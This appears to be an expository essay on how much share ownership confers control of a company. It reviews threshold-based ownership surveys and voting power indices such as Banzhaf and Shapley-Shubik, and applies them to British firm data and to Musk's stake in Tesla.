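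Jean-Marie Chevalier attributed the difference between his results and Larner's to the threshold. Cheffins and Bank make the same point about the surveys that questioned dispersed ownership in these years. Nearly all used a 5 percent threshold, and at 10 percent they would probably have found management control in most companies. Cheffins and Bank regard 5 percent as the lowest realistic threshold, since a smaller stake is unlikely to decide a vote.

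That cannot be the whole explanation, because Edward Herman also used 5 percent and got almost the same result as Larner. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb left out transport companies and utilities, and their sample included much smaller firms, which tend to have owners with larger stakes. The bigger difference was probably whose shares they counted. Pedersen and Tabb accepted any single party with 5 percent, and one of their sources was a congressional report on shares held by banks. Herman counted a 5 percent stake only if it belonged to a group he thought was in control, and he did not think banks usually were.

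### Zeitlin and the bank-control school

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin took these contradictory results as evidence against the separation of ownership and control. In 1974 he argued that it might be a "pseudofact", a claim that everyone accepts without good evidence. In a letter to The New York Review of Books he called it "socially plausible but deceptive".

Zeitlin also argued that researchers confused running a company with controlling it. *The Effects of Corporate Control on Profit Rates & Dividend Payout Ratios* (Niemonen, 1982) sets out the argument that salaried managers may fill nearly every post in a large company while a family that holds few of those posts still controls the people in them. Means had drawn the same distinction with his example of the guardian who hires a manager. It is a good objection to anyone who infers management control because a company's president owns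 few shares, but it has less force against Larner, who also looked for large outside holders.

Other critics thought the large outside holders were banks. American banks could own few shares themselves, but their trust departments held and voted shares for customers. In 1968 a congressional subcommittee chaired by Wright Patman reported on 49 large banks and 650 large companies. In nearly a third of the companies, one of the banks held at least 5 percent of the common stock, and in nearly three fifths, one had a representative on the board. Robert Fitch and Mary Oppenheimer concluded that ownership and control had come together again in the trust departments of Wall Street banks.

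David Kotz turned this idea into a rule in 1978. A bank had partial control if it could vote at least 5 percent of the shares and nobody held 10 percent. It had full control if it could vote at least 10 percent, no one else held that much, and it was also a leading supplier of capital or strongly represented on the board. By this rule, banks controlled 52 of the 200 largest non-financial companies in 1969. Kotz claimed that "ultimate power" rested with the bankers, although by his own count the other 148 companies were not under any bank control.

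Herman doubted that the banks controlled even the 52. Trust departments rarely voted against management, and when a company disappointed them they generally sold the shares. Cheffins and Bank add several reasons for this caution. Customers could sue a bank that used their shares to win business for itself. A bank that bought shares to gain control risked earning less than its competitors. Most trust departments had internal rules that kept their holdings below 10 percent of any class of shares.

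The critics had the stronger argument, and it exposes a serious problem with fixed thresholds. Suppose a bank holds 6 percent of a company and always votes for management's candidates. A 5 percent rule would classify the bank as a controlling outside owner, even though its shares make the managers harder to remove.

### The 20 and 10 percent lines abroad

In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer applied the method to 27 wealthy economies. They traced shareholdings back to the ultimate owners of large companies and counted a company as widely held if no owner had 20 percent of the votes. They then repeated the count at 10 percent. Relatively few companies were widely held, except in economies with very good protection for shareholders. Families or the state typically controlled the companies that were not widely held.

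The United States was one of the exceptions. Of its 20 most valuable companies, 16 had no 10 percent holder. Among medium-sized American companies, nine tenths had no 20 percent holder, but only half had no 10 percent holder. Whether dispersed ownership was the rule among these companies or only as common as the alternative therefore depended on which threshold the researchers chose.

### Whether dispersed ownership is a myth

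Clifford Holderness's *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) challenged the view that American companies had unusually diffuse ownership. Holderness took a random sample of 375 companies listed on American exchanges in 1995 and collected their shareholdings by hand from official filings. He defined a "blockholder" as anyone who owned at least 5 percent of a company's shares. Ninety-six percent of the companies had a blockholder, and blockholders together owned an average of 39 percent of the shares. Where there was a blockholder, the largest stake averaged 26 percent.

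Cheffins and Bank agree that such holders are common but defend a narrower claim, that the typical very large American company has no shareholder with a dominant stake. They focus on very large companies because those in the S&P 500 were only about a tenth of listed American companies but made up roughly three quarters of the market's value. They also cite a survey by Gadhoum, Lang and Young of 3,607 American public companies, in which 60 percent had a shareholder with at least 10 percent and 28 percent had one with at least 20 percent. Among the 500 largest, the figures were 39 and 14 percent.

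Much of the dispute therefore comes from different definitions, which suit different purposes. VoxEU's *The role of blockholders in governance* describes a blockholder as someone with a large enough stake to have a reason to monitor the managers. A 5 percent stake may be plenty for that, but it is a much weaker basis for choosing the board. In the hypothetical company with 10 million shares, the 5 percent investor had good reason to study the ballot but would have lost money on an average campaign.

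Some of the disagreement is about facts. Marco Becht found that 49 percent of 1,309 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and 42 percent of 2,831 companies on NASDAQ had no 5 percent holder. Holderness drew his sample from essentially the same population, but only 4 percent of his companies had no such holder. Cheffins and Bank concede that Holderness's data may be better, since Becht relied on a commercial database. Holderness also gets some support from an earlier survey, in which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found a 5 percent holder in 78 percent of 456 very large companies in 1980.

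Cheffins and Bank counter with figures from the index company Standard & Poor's. In 2004 it began to exclude large "strategic" holdings, such as those of founders, directors, governments and other companies, when it weighted its indices. Only 36 percent of the 600 companies in its index of small firms had strategic holdings above 10 percent. The comparison is limited because Standard & Poor's did not count investment funds as strategic holders and ignored stakes below 10 percent. Its figures therefore cannot show how many companies had a 5 percent holder. They do suggest that Holderness's average of 26 percent was not a typical largest stake. A minority of companies with very large owners could have pulled the average up.

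The business historian Leslie Hannah also disputed the conventional story. In 2007 he argued that ownership and control had separated in London by 1900, while rich families still dominated American business. He estimated that the boards of large American industrial companies typically held perhaps half of the votes. Cheffins and Bank reply with Herman's data on 40 of the largest American companies in 1900 and 1901. Only five had a majority owner, and all five were industrial companies rather than railways.

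Hannah and Herman were measuring different things, because directors can together hold half of the votes without any one of them owning a majority. Cheffins and Bank have a stronger reply to Hannah's claim that the American stock market was small. Hannah counted 123 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but investors could trade the shares of 682 companies on exchanges across the country.

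### One set of companies at several thresholds

Comparisons between surveys always leave some doubt, because the companies, years and records differ along with the threshold. Dennis Leech, an economist at Warwick, avoids this problem in *Minority Control* (1999) by applying several thresholds to the same data. He studied 444 large British companies that had no majority shareholder in 1985 or 1986. His data included every holding of at least 0.25 percent, and he had used names and addresses to identify the real owners behind nominee accounts. In the table, a company counts as owner-controlled if its largest holder's stake exceeds the threshold.

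| Threshold | Owner-controlled companies | Percentage of the 444 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 403 | 91 |
| 10 percent | 259 | 58 |
| 20 percent | 134 | 30 |
| 30 percent | 49 | 11 |
| 40 percent | 19 | 4 |

Researchers or regulators had already used each of the first four thresholds. Chevalier used 5 percent, Larner 10, and La Porta and colleagues 20, while the London Stock Exchange defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30 percent of the votes. In these data, owners controlled nine tenths of the companies by Chevalier's threshold, but about one in nine by the Stock Exchange's.

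No choice of percentage would solve the problem, because a fixed rule doesn't account for the other shareholders. The largest holder in the insurer Sun Life had 22.2 percent of the shares, and the next largest had 3.5 percent. At Liberty, the London department store, the largest holder had 22.6 percent, and the second largest was within a tenth of a percentage point of that. A 20 percent rule would class both companies as controlled by an owner, even though Liberty's second-largest holder could cancel out nearly all of the largest holder's votes and Sun Life's could cancel out less than a sixth.

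## Voting power: why scattered opponents make a minority strong

A measure of voting power must take account of everyone else's votes to distinguish Sun Life's largest holder from Liberty's. The mathematics for this goes back to *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*, published in 1946 by Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist. Penrose considered a "resolute" bloc among people who vote at random.

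Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin to vote yes or no. Most of their votes cancel out. The typical gap between the yes and no votes, as measured by the standard deviation, is 100, the square root of 10,000. If 100 more people join and all vote yes, they can overcome a typical majority for no, and they win about 84 percent of the time despite being only 1 percent of the electorate. A bloc of 200 wins about 98 percent of the time.

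With a million random voters, the standard deviation of the margin is 1,000 votes. A bloc of 1,000 has the same 84 percent chance of winning with a tenth of 1 percent of the electorate. As the electorate grows, the bloc needs more people but a smaller share of the total. It wins by outvoting the others without changing anyone's mind, unlike the committed minorities that psychologists and physicists have studied.

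Penrose's voters have one vote each, but shareholders may have a hundred or a million, so later researchers needed a way to measure power when votes are unequal.

### Counting decisive votes

The American lawyer John Banzhaf, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), defined voting power as the ability to affect decisions by voting. He used a stockholders' meeting as an example of a vote in which people have unequal power. But a stockholder's power need not be proportional to their shares.

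Leech (2001), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, gives the example of a company whose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 percent. No one has a majority alone, but any two do together. The holder of 2 percent can therefore affect the result as much as either of the others.

The Banzhaf index measures a holder's voting power by counting the combinations of other holders voting yes that would lose without this holder's votes and win with them. Each such combination is called a swing. The 2 percent holder's swings can be counted by hand.

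| Other holders voting yes | Their votes | Votes with the 2 percent holder | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | No |
| The first 49 percent holder | 49 | 51 | Yes |
| The second 49 percent holder | 49 | 51 | Yes |
| Both | 98 | 100 | No |

Two of the four combinations are swings, so the index is one half. For either of the larger holders, the others' votes can total 0, 2, 49 or 51. Adding 49 turns defeat into victory when that total is 2 or 49, so each larger holder's index is also one half.

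This version is the absolute Banzhaf index. It is the probability that a holder's votes decide the result if every other holder votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. Penrose proposed it in 1946, as Leech points out, and Banzhaf was one of several people who later reinvented it. Many researchers use a normalised version, which divides each holder's figure by the total for all holders. Here that gives each of the three holders one third. The normalised figures add up to 1 and show relative power, but they are no longer probabilities.

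Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Holders join the yes side one at a time, and the one whose votes first produce a majority is pivotal. A holder's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that holder is pivotal. With stakes of 49, 49 and 2 percent, the second holder to join always completes the majority. Each holder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third, the same as the normalised Banzhaf index.

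The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ when three holders have stakes of 50, 25 and 25 percent and a proposal needs more than half of the votes. The largest holder's votes are decisive in three of the four possible combinations of the others' votes, and each smaller holder's votes are decisive in one of four. The largest holder therefore has three of the five decisive positions, a normalised Banzhaf index of 60 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on the six orders in which the holders could come to support the proposal. The largest holder's votes complete the majority in four of them, which gives an index of 67 percent. The gap between the indices can be much larger when there are thousands of holders.

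John Cubbin and Dennis Leech introduced a third measure, the degree of control, in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control* (1983). It is the probability that the largest holder is on the winning side when all the others vote at random. With stakes of 49, 49 and 2 percent, a 49 percent holder loses only if both of the others vote the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time, so the degree of control is three quarters.

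The degree of control starts at 50 percent, because even a holder with no power would be on the winning side half the time by luck. A holder who decides a fraction β of the votes wins all of those and half of the rest. The degree of control, α, is therefore β + (1 − β)/2, and rearranging gives

β = 2α − 1.

In the example, 2 × ¾ − 1 = ½, which matches the count in the table. The degree of control (how often the largest holder wins) and the absolute Banzhaf index (how often that holder's votes change the outcome) therefore contain the same information.

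### How large a bloc has to be

Leech also considers a company in which one shareholder has 30 percent and seventy others have 1 percent each. A proposal needs 51 percent to pass, so the large holder's vote decides the result whenever between 21 and 50 of the small holders vote yes. If every shareholder votes by coin toss, an average of 35 small holders vote yes, and the number very rarely falls outside that range. The large holder therefore decides more than 99.9 percent of votes, while each small holder decides about one in 7,300. With 30 times as many shares as a small holder, the large holder is more than 7,000 times as likely to decide a vote.

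Counting combinations becomes impractical when many holders have stakes of different sizes, but the degree of control has a simple approximation. Let *w* be the bloc's share of all votes, and let *w*₂, *w*₃, …, *w*ₙ be the shares of the other holders. If every other holder votes, the bloc starts with a lead of *w*, and each of their stakes is equally likely to add to that lead or subtract from it.

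A holder with stake *w*ᵢ changes the lead by zero on average, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of *w*ᵢ². Since the holders vote independently, their variances add up. The others' combined effect on the lead therefore has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of their squared stakes. If there are many of them and none is very large, this combined effect roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. The bloc loses only if the others move the lead against it by more than *w*, so

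α = Φ( *w* / √(*w*₂² + *w*₃² + … + *w*ₙ²) ).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. It is 84 percent when *z* is 1, about 98 percent when *z* is 2, and 99 percent when *z* is 2.33.

The sum includes every holder except the bloc. Leech's 1999 working paper mistakenly subtracts the bloc's squared stake from a sum that already leaves it out.

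Dispersion helps the bloc because the formula squares each opponent's share of the votes. One opponent with 10 percent of the votes adds 0.01 to the sum. If a hundred people own that 10 percent in equal parts, they add only 0.0001 in total. Their votes mostly cancel each other out, so their typical net effect is a tenth as large.

If *n* other holders share the remaining votes equally, each has (1 − *w*)/*n*, and the formula becomes

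α = Φ( *w*√*n* / (1 − *w*) ).

| Number of equal other holders | How often a 5 percent bloc wins | Bloc needed to win 99 percent of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 percent | 19 percent |
| 1,000 | 95 percent | 7 percent |
| 10,000 | Nearly always | 2.3 percent |

In the hypothetical company with 95,000 small holders, the small holders' net vote has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percent of the shares. The 5 percent investor's stake is 16 times that, so on these assumptions the investor would practically never lose.

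Real 5 percent holders are far less secure than that. The calculation assumes that there is no other large holder and that all the other shareholders vote, independently and without leaning to either side. Any of these assumptions can fail, and how large a bloc must be to have control depends heavily on which ones do.

### A second large holder

The best evidence on the first assumption comes from the 444 British companies that Leech had classified by fixed thresholds. He drew them from the data used in *Ownership Structure, Control Type Classifications and the Performance of Large British Companies* (Leech and Leahy, 1991), which classified control both by fixed percentages and by the degree of control. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) calculates the Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices for each company, and the 2001 article gives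 the absolute Banzhaf index.

The records left out holdings below 0.25 percent, so Leech made each calculation twice, first assuming that as few people as possible held the missing shares, with 0.25 percent each, and then assuming that infinitely many people held them in infinitesimal stakes. Where the two results differ, the table gives both.

| Company | Largest stake | Second-largest stake | Absolute Banzhaf index | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
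|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | Over 99.9% | 98–100% | 28% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 50% | 20–23% | 25% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | Over 99% | 93–97% | 45% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 86–87% | 37–55% | 36% |

Sun Life's largest holder had almost complete control by either Banzhaf index, while Liberty's had little more power than the second-largest. When Liberty's two large holders disagree, their votes nearly cancel out and the largest wins about half the time. When they agree, their combined 45 percent wins almost every time. If they are equally likely to agree or disagree, the largest wins about three quarters of the time, so its absolute index is about one half.

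Securicor and Bulgin differ in the same way, though less sharply. Bulgin's two largest holders had 53 percent of the votes between them, so the largest always wins when the second agrees. When the second disagrees, the largest leads by 9 percentage points, other holders have the remaining 47 percent, and the largest wins about 86 percent of the time. That is a strong position, but much weaker than that of Securicor's largest holder, who had nearly the same stake.

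The two versions of the Banzhaf index also differ widely for Bulgin. By the absolute index, the largest holder's votes decide at least 86 percent of the results, but by the normalized index, its share of the total power may be only 37 percent. The share is lower because the other holders' votes are sometimes decisive too, and there are so many of these holders that their small indices add up to a large total. The absolute index is easier to interpret when judging whether one holder controls a company, and Leech preferred it for that purpose.

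If the small holders are infinitely numerous, independent and evenly divided, their votes cancel out exactly and the large holders alone decide the outcome, as Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1979. One large holder then has complete control if its stake is bigger than all the other large stakes combined. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech 2010) shows that a 30 percent holder has all the power if there are two other large holders with 10 percent each. If those two have 20 and 10 percent, they can match the largest holder by uniting, and its share of the power falls to 60 percent.

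This states more exactly Means's condition that nobody else should have enough shares to form the nucleus of a rival majority. Several holders together can form that nucleus. At the engineering firm United Spring & Steel, the three largest stakes were 12.3, 10.9 and 9.8 percent, and the largest holder's absolute index was only about 50 percent. At International Signal & Control, a stake of 16.3 percent had an index above 98 percent because the next largest stake was 3.2 percent.

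In Leech's data, the largest shareholder often had a large rival. In 85 companies the largest holder had a stake of between 20 and 30 percent, and in 47 of those the second-largest had at least 10 percent. Even a stake above 40 percent did not always secure control. At M and G Group, where the two largest holders had 43 and 32 percent, the largest had only 58 to 67 percent of the voting power by the normalised Banzhaf index.

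When large holders vote together, their bloc gains shares and faces fewer of the opponents most able to stop it. Leech counted a bloc as controlling if its absolute index was above 99.99 percent. The largest holder alone passed that test in about 5 percent of the companies, the six largest together in 75 percent, and the ten largest together in 98 percent. The six largest held a majority of the shares in only 30 percent of the companies. In another 45 percent, they would have had control without a majority.

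These blocs were hypothetical, but the calculation would give the same result whether the holders formally agreed to vote together or all followed the same recommendation.

### Why Leech rejected the Shapley-Shubik index

The Shapley-Shubik index gives very different results for these companies. It barely distinguishes Sun Life from Liberty, and it gives Securicor's largest holder 45 percent of the power. When one large holder has a share *w* of the votes and the rest is split among an infinite number of tiny holders, the large holder's index equals *w*/(1 − *w*). A 20 percent stake then has 25 percent of the power, only a little more than its share of the votes, and a 40 percent stake has 67 percent.

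To choose between the indices, Leech used Berle and Means's case studies and the London Stock Exchange's 30 percent threshold as outside evidence about who controlled companies. He concluded that a good index should be close to 1 almost always for stakes above 30 percent, often for stakes between 20 and 30 percent, and almost never for stakes below 15 percent.

The Shapley-Shubik index failed. Nineteen companies had a holder with a stake of more than 40 percent, and the index exceeded 90 percent in only three or four of them. For stakes between 20 and 30 percent, it never rose above 42 percent. The normalised Banzhaf index exceeded 95 percent in 18 of the 19 companies and varied widely among companies where the holder's stake was smaller.

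Leech concluded that the results gave no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. That seems generous to the normalised version, which exceeded 95 percent in only 4 to 10 of the 85 companies with stakes between 20 and 30 percent, too few to count as "often". The absolute version does better. In Leech's working paper, it exceeded 90 percent in 32 of those 85 companies and in 24 of the 30 with stakes between 30 and 40 percent.

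The test also relies on experts' rules of thumb. If Berle and Means and the Stock Exchange overestimated how much power a 20 or 30 percent stake gives, an index that agrees with them overestimates it too. The comparison of Sun Life with Liberty is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Any sensible measure of control should respond strongly when a second holder can cancel the largest holder's votes, and the Shapley-Shubik index hardly does.

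Leech, following the sociologist James Coleman, also gives theoretical reasons to doubt that index. It derives from a theory of bargaining in which the winners of a vote divide a fixed prize among themselves. That may suit parties that form a government and share out the ministries, but not shareholders voting to replace a company's managers. If the new managers do well, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, including those who voted against them.

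Coleman also objected to how the index weights the combinations of voters. Because it counts orders, it gives every size of coalition the same total weight. With 100 other holders, the single combination in which nobody else votes yes counts as much as all of the roughly 10²⁹ combinations in which exactly 50 do. The Banzhaf index gives every combination equal weight, so most of its weight falls on nearly even splits, which a modest bloc can decide.

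### The objection that votes are not coin tosses

The Banzhaf index unrealistically assumes that shareholders vote at random. Leech accepts this criticism and calls the assumption a convenience for measuring formal voting power. The index leaves out what shareholders want and what they are voting on, so it cannot forecast any particular election. An index of 99 percent for Sun Life's largest holder does not mean the holder would win 99 percent of real contests.

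Leech argues that the assumption is still reasonable for the questions shareholders have to settle. If one option clearly made their shares more valuable, everyone would vote for it and no bloc would matter. A contested vote is more likely to involve two candidates with similar records, or two takeover bids that offer different mixtures of cash and shares. An outsider cannot easily predict how any given shareholder will vote on such a choice.

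This is a good reason to treat each vote as uncertain, but it does not show that the votes are independent. Two investors may be equally unsure about a takeover bid, read the same analysis of it, and reach the same decision. Independence makes the votes of a large crowd cancel out. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, points out that it is also needed for Penrose's well-known rule that a country's voting power in an international body should be proportional to the square root of its population.

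The coin-toss model also predicts results that are much too close. With a million independent voters, the yes side would almost always get between 49.85 and 50.15 percent, but elections with millions of voters routinely produce margins of several percentage points.

We can relax the assumption and still use the mathematics. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration and ignore any second large holder.

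### Votes that move together

Correlated votes are votes that tend to move together because the voters share information, advice or loyalties. Suppose the bloc wins 50 percent of the other holders' votes on average, but news that affects all of them alike makes this share vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A hundred holders with equal stakes, voting independently, would produce the same variation, because 50 divided by the square root of 100 is 5.

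Adding more holders reduces the variation from individual choices but not the shared swing. However many holders there are, they behave like about 100 independent ones. The 5 percent investor facing 95,000 small holders would then win about 70 percent of the time instead of nearly always, and would need a stake of about 19 percent to win 99 percent of the time.

| Standard deviation of the shared swing | Equivalent number of independent holders | Bloc needed to win 99 percent of votes |
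|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,500 | 4.4 percent |
| 2 percentage points | 625 | 8.5 percent |
| 5 percentage points | 100 | 19 percent |
| 10 percentage points | 25 | 32 percent |

The number of shareholders is a poor guide to how dispersed their votes are. A minority bloc may find it harder to control a company with a million shareholders who all react the same way to the same news than one with a few thousand who vote independently.

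Correlation also helps explain why the two indices disagree. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that each corresponds to a different assumption about how people vote. Under the Banzhaf index, everyone decides independently, with an even chance of yes or no. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, everyone has the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This amounts to a shared swing with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points.

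Seen this way, choosing between the indices partly means judging how strongly shareholders' votes move together. For a 20 percent bloc among countless small holders, the Banzhaf index is practically 100 percent and the Shapley-Shubik index is 25 percent. The bloc's actual power is probably somewhere in between. With a shared swing of 10 points, for example, it would decide about 79 percent of votes. American voting records offer some evidence of how large such swings are at actual companies.

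When the other voters swing together, the bloc is less secure, because the swing is as likely to go against it as for it. If they follow the bloc's lead instead, their votes add to its own and make it more secure.

### Opponents who lean one way or stay at home

Small holders may also lean against the bloc from the start. If they are numerous and independent and split 55 to 45 against it, its opponents lead by 10 percent of the small holders' votes. The bloc overcomes this lead if *w* is greater than 0.10 × (1 − *w*), so it needs about 9 percent of all votes cast. More generally, if the small holders' margin against the bloc is *m*, the bloc needs more than *m*/(1 + *m*), which is about 17 percent for a 60 to 40 split and about 23 percent for 65 to 35.

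A lean among small holders matters more than their number, because adding more holders does not cancel it out. If they vote independently, a larger crowd also makes the result nearly certain one way or the other. When a million small holders lean 55 to 45 against a bloc, the bloc almost always loses with 8 percent of the votes and almost always wins with 10 percent.

Low turnout works in the bloc's favour. Let *t* be the turnout among the other holders, while the bloc casts all of its own votes. The others then cast *t* × (1 − *w*) of the total, and the bloc outvotes them even if they are unanimous once

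*w* > *t*/(1 + *t*).

If holders of half the other shares vote, the bloc needs just over a third of all shares to be certain of winning. It needs about 23 percent if turnout among the other shares is 30 percent, and about 9 percent if it is 10 percent. Turnout for the company as a whole is higher than *t* because it includes the bloc's own votes.

The bloc needs much less than this if its opponents are not unanimous. The next table assumes that the other voters lean 55 to 45 against the bloc on average, with a shared swing of 5 percentage points.

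| Turnout among the other holders | Bloc needed to win 99 percent of votes |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 14 percent |
| 30 percent | 9 percent |

With these invented but ordinary numbers, the size of the required bloc varies across much of the range that lawyers and researchers have proposed as fixed thresholds. Dillon, Read's estimate of 15 or 20 percent could be right for one company and badly wrong for another with the same number of shareholders, if the two groups of shareholders differ in turnout or in how much they dislike the bloc.

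Leech's indices leave out abstention because he assumed that every shareholder had enough reason to vote. He recognised that this assumption is doubtful for small holders, and expected that a model in which they abstained would show fairly small stakes to be very powerful. He therefore thought that counting everyone biased his results against finding powerful shareholders.

That holds if the holders who don't vote would have voted much like those who do. The model by Zachariadis and colleagues gives a reason to expect otherwise, since supporters of the side that looks likely to win have less reason to vote than its opponents do. Suppose turnout among the other holders falls from 100 to 50 percent, but the bloc's supporters drop out at a higher rate than its opponents, so the split among those who vote worsens from 55–45 against the bloc to 60–40. With the same 5-point swing, the bloc then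 needs about 18 percent to win 99 percent of votes. That is less than the 25 percent it needed at full turnout, but more than the 14 percent it would need if supporters and opponents had dropped out at the same rate.

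## How small a stake is enough in today's American companies

A shareholder with a minority of the votes can win either by owning so many shares that opponents can hardly outvote them or by persuading enough of the other shareholders, which may require owning almost no shares. Rockefeller combined the two in 1929, when he started with 14.5 percent and other holders supplied most of the votes.

In American companies today, a stake that dominates the vote is usually between 20 and 30 percent. A shareholder can win with far less by persuading other shareholders, and the best-known such victory took about one share in 5,000. People who say that a small stake is enough to control a company often confuse dominating the vote with winning by persuasion.

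### Stakes that dominate the vote

In *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), Georgetown law professor Zytnick looked for the level of ownership at which a shareholder can practically dictate the result of a contested election by voting alone. Zytnick studied the largest shareholders of American public companies and calculated how often each one's votes would be decisive across the possible coalitions of other holders, a measure known as the absolute Banzhaf index. If everyone else voted at random, a holder with a voting power of 80 percent would win 90 percent of elections, and a holder with a voting power of 99 percent would win 99.5 percent.

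At many companies the largest shareholder is one of the big fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street or Fidelity. But mutual funds rarely own more than 20 percent of a company. When the largest shareholder owns more than that, it is typically an individual, a hedge fund, a family office or a parent company.

In about two thirds of companies whose largest holder has 25 to 30 percent of the shares, that holder's voting power exceeds 80 percent, and in nearly a third it exceeds 99 percent. Some holders with only about 20 percent also have voting power above 99 percent. The median largest holder in the 25 to 30 percent range owns more shares than the next four holders combined, and in the 30 to 35 percent range it owns more than the next nine combined.

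The size of the stake explains only about half of the differences in voting power between companies. When Zytnick also accounted for how concentrated ownership was among the other large holders, the figure rose to 84 percent. In Leech's earlier British data, almost identical stakes in Sun Life and Liberty also gave very different voting power.

Zytnick suggests that a 22 percent holder among scattered owners may be far more powerful than a 35 percent holder who faces several large, cohesive ones. In an invented example, a thousand equal holders share the other 78 percent and vote independently, and the 22 percent holder's index is practically 100 percent. In a second invented example, a 35 percent holder faces two others with 20 percent each, and countless small holders own the remaining 25 percent. The largest holder loses whenever both of the others oppose it, which happens a quarter of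 the time if they vote at random, so its index is only 50 percent.

These results, like Leech's, assume that the other shareholders vote at random. The next table drops that assumption and shows how often a holder would win if everyone voted and there were no second large holder. The other votes lean against the holder by different amounts, with a shared swing of 10 percentage points.

| Stake | Others evenly split | Others 55–45 against | Others 60–40 against | Others 65–35 against |
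|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 81 percent | 65 percent | 45 percent | 27 percent |
| 22 percent | 92 percent | 82 percent | 66 percent | 46 percent |
| 27.5 percent | 97 percent | 92 percent | 82 percent | 65 percent |

A holder in Zytnick's 25 to 30 percent range could expect to keep control despite ordinary unpopularity, but a holder with 15 percent could not. Even 27.5 percent doesn't guarantee control if other shareholders are deeply dissatisfied. "Dominate" is therefore a fair word for a stake in the high twenties if nobody else holds a large one, but it overstates the control Rockefeller had.

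### Elon Musk's 22 percent of Tesla

Tesla is a hard case because Musk's stake was near the bottom of the range in which dominance is plausible. Laster recounts two Delaware decisions on whether he controlled the company. In 2018, shareholders were challenging Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, which Musk's relatives had co-founded. Vice Chancellor Slights ruled that the claim that Musk controlled Tesla with 22.1 percent of the shares was plausible enough for the case to proceed. In 2024, after a trial over Musk's pay, Chancellor McCormick found that he had controlled Tesla with 21.9 percent, at least for the process that set his pay.

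According to McCormick, if holders of 80 percent of the shares took part in a contested vote, Musk could win with about one in three of the other votes, while an opponent would need at least 71 percent of them. The formula for minority control gives nearly the same figures, 31 percent for Musk and 69 percent for the opponent.

That is a very high bar. Even Rockefeller won only about 58.5 percent of the other shareholders' votes. In a 2011 case, another Delaware judge, Chancellor Chandler, found that no challenger had ever won 67 percent of the vote. Leo Strine, who later became the state's chief justice, had written that majorities of 60 or 67 percent among disinterested voters were more typical of sham elections in dictatorships.

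Tesla's bylaws also required more than a simple majority for some decisions, which made Musk's stake more useful as a veto. If a change needs the votes of two thirds of all shares and a fifth of the shares do not vote, a 22 percent holder can block it alone, because at most 58 percent of the shares remain to vote for it.

Both judges relied on more than votes. Musk was chief executive and chairman, had close ties to several directors, and had pushed out managers who displeased him. Tesla said in its filings that it was "highly dependent" on him. Strine and his co-authors, Lawrence Hamermesh and Jack Jacobs, objected that an executive does not become a controlling stockholder by being valuable to the company. They wanted courts to look only at voting power. Laster replied that American courts had weighed such roles alongside shares for a century.

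Working control means being able in practice to choose the board, which is a separate matter from the legal question of who should owe duties to the other shareholders. Musk's position probably helped him do this, because shareholders who believe that a company cannot manage without someone are unlikely to vote against that person. Tesla's example therefore doesn't show how much control a 22 percent stake would give a holder whom nobody admired.

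The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the pay judgment in December 2025. Earlier that year, the state's lawmakers had passed a law that no one with less than a third of the voting power could count as a controlling shareholder on the basis of shares alone.

### How many of the other shares vote

McCormick's figures were based on an assumed turnout of 80 percent of the shares. At a lower turnout, Musk would have needed less support. The most detailed record of turnout comes from Broadridge, which handles voting for shares held through brokers and custodian banks. Its *ProxyPulse* (2025) gives the percentage of shares that each kind of owner voted in the first half of each year.

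| Owners | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail holders | 30.1 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| Institutions | 83.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 76.6 |

Retail holders, individuals who own shares directly, have consistently voted close to 30 percent of their shares. Institutions vote a much higher percentage, but less than the 90 percent that FINRA's guide gives, and their rate has fallen every year. Broadridge attributes the decline mainly to smaller institutions voting less, particularly at small companies.

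In 2025, retail accounts held 29 percent of the shares that Broadridge processed, and institutions held 71 percent. Together, they voted about 62.5 percent of their shares. At that turnout, a holder with Musk's 21.9 percent would need about 23 percent of the other votes, instead of 31 percent.

This figure is not directly comparable with the 84 percent average quorum in Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026). The two cover different years, and a quorum includes the shares that brokers vote on routine matters for clients who send no instructions. Brokers have not been allowed to cast such votes in director elections since 2010. The number of shares voted in a director election can therefore be far smaller than the quorum, and anyone who uses the quorum as the turnout will overestimate the stake needed to win.

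Retail ownership matters most to this calculation. Suppose a holder has 20 percent of a company and always votes. If retail investors own a tenth of the other shares and institutions own the rest, then at the 2025 rates about 72 percent of those other shares vote, and the holder needs about 33 percent of their votes to reach a majority. If retail investors own six tenths, only about 47 percent of the other shares vote, and the holder needs about 24 percent of their votes. Zytnick also finds that the gap between ownership and voting power is especially wide at companies with many retail owners. When retail investors vote, they are less likely than institutions to change sides in a contest, so an opponent has fewer votes to win over.

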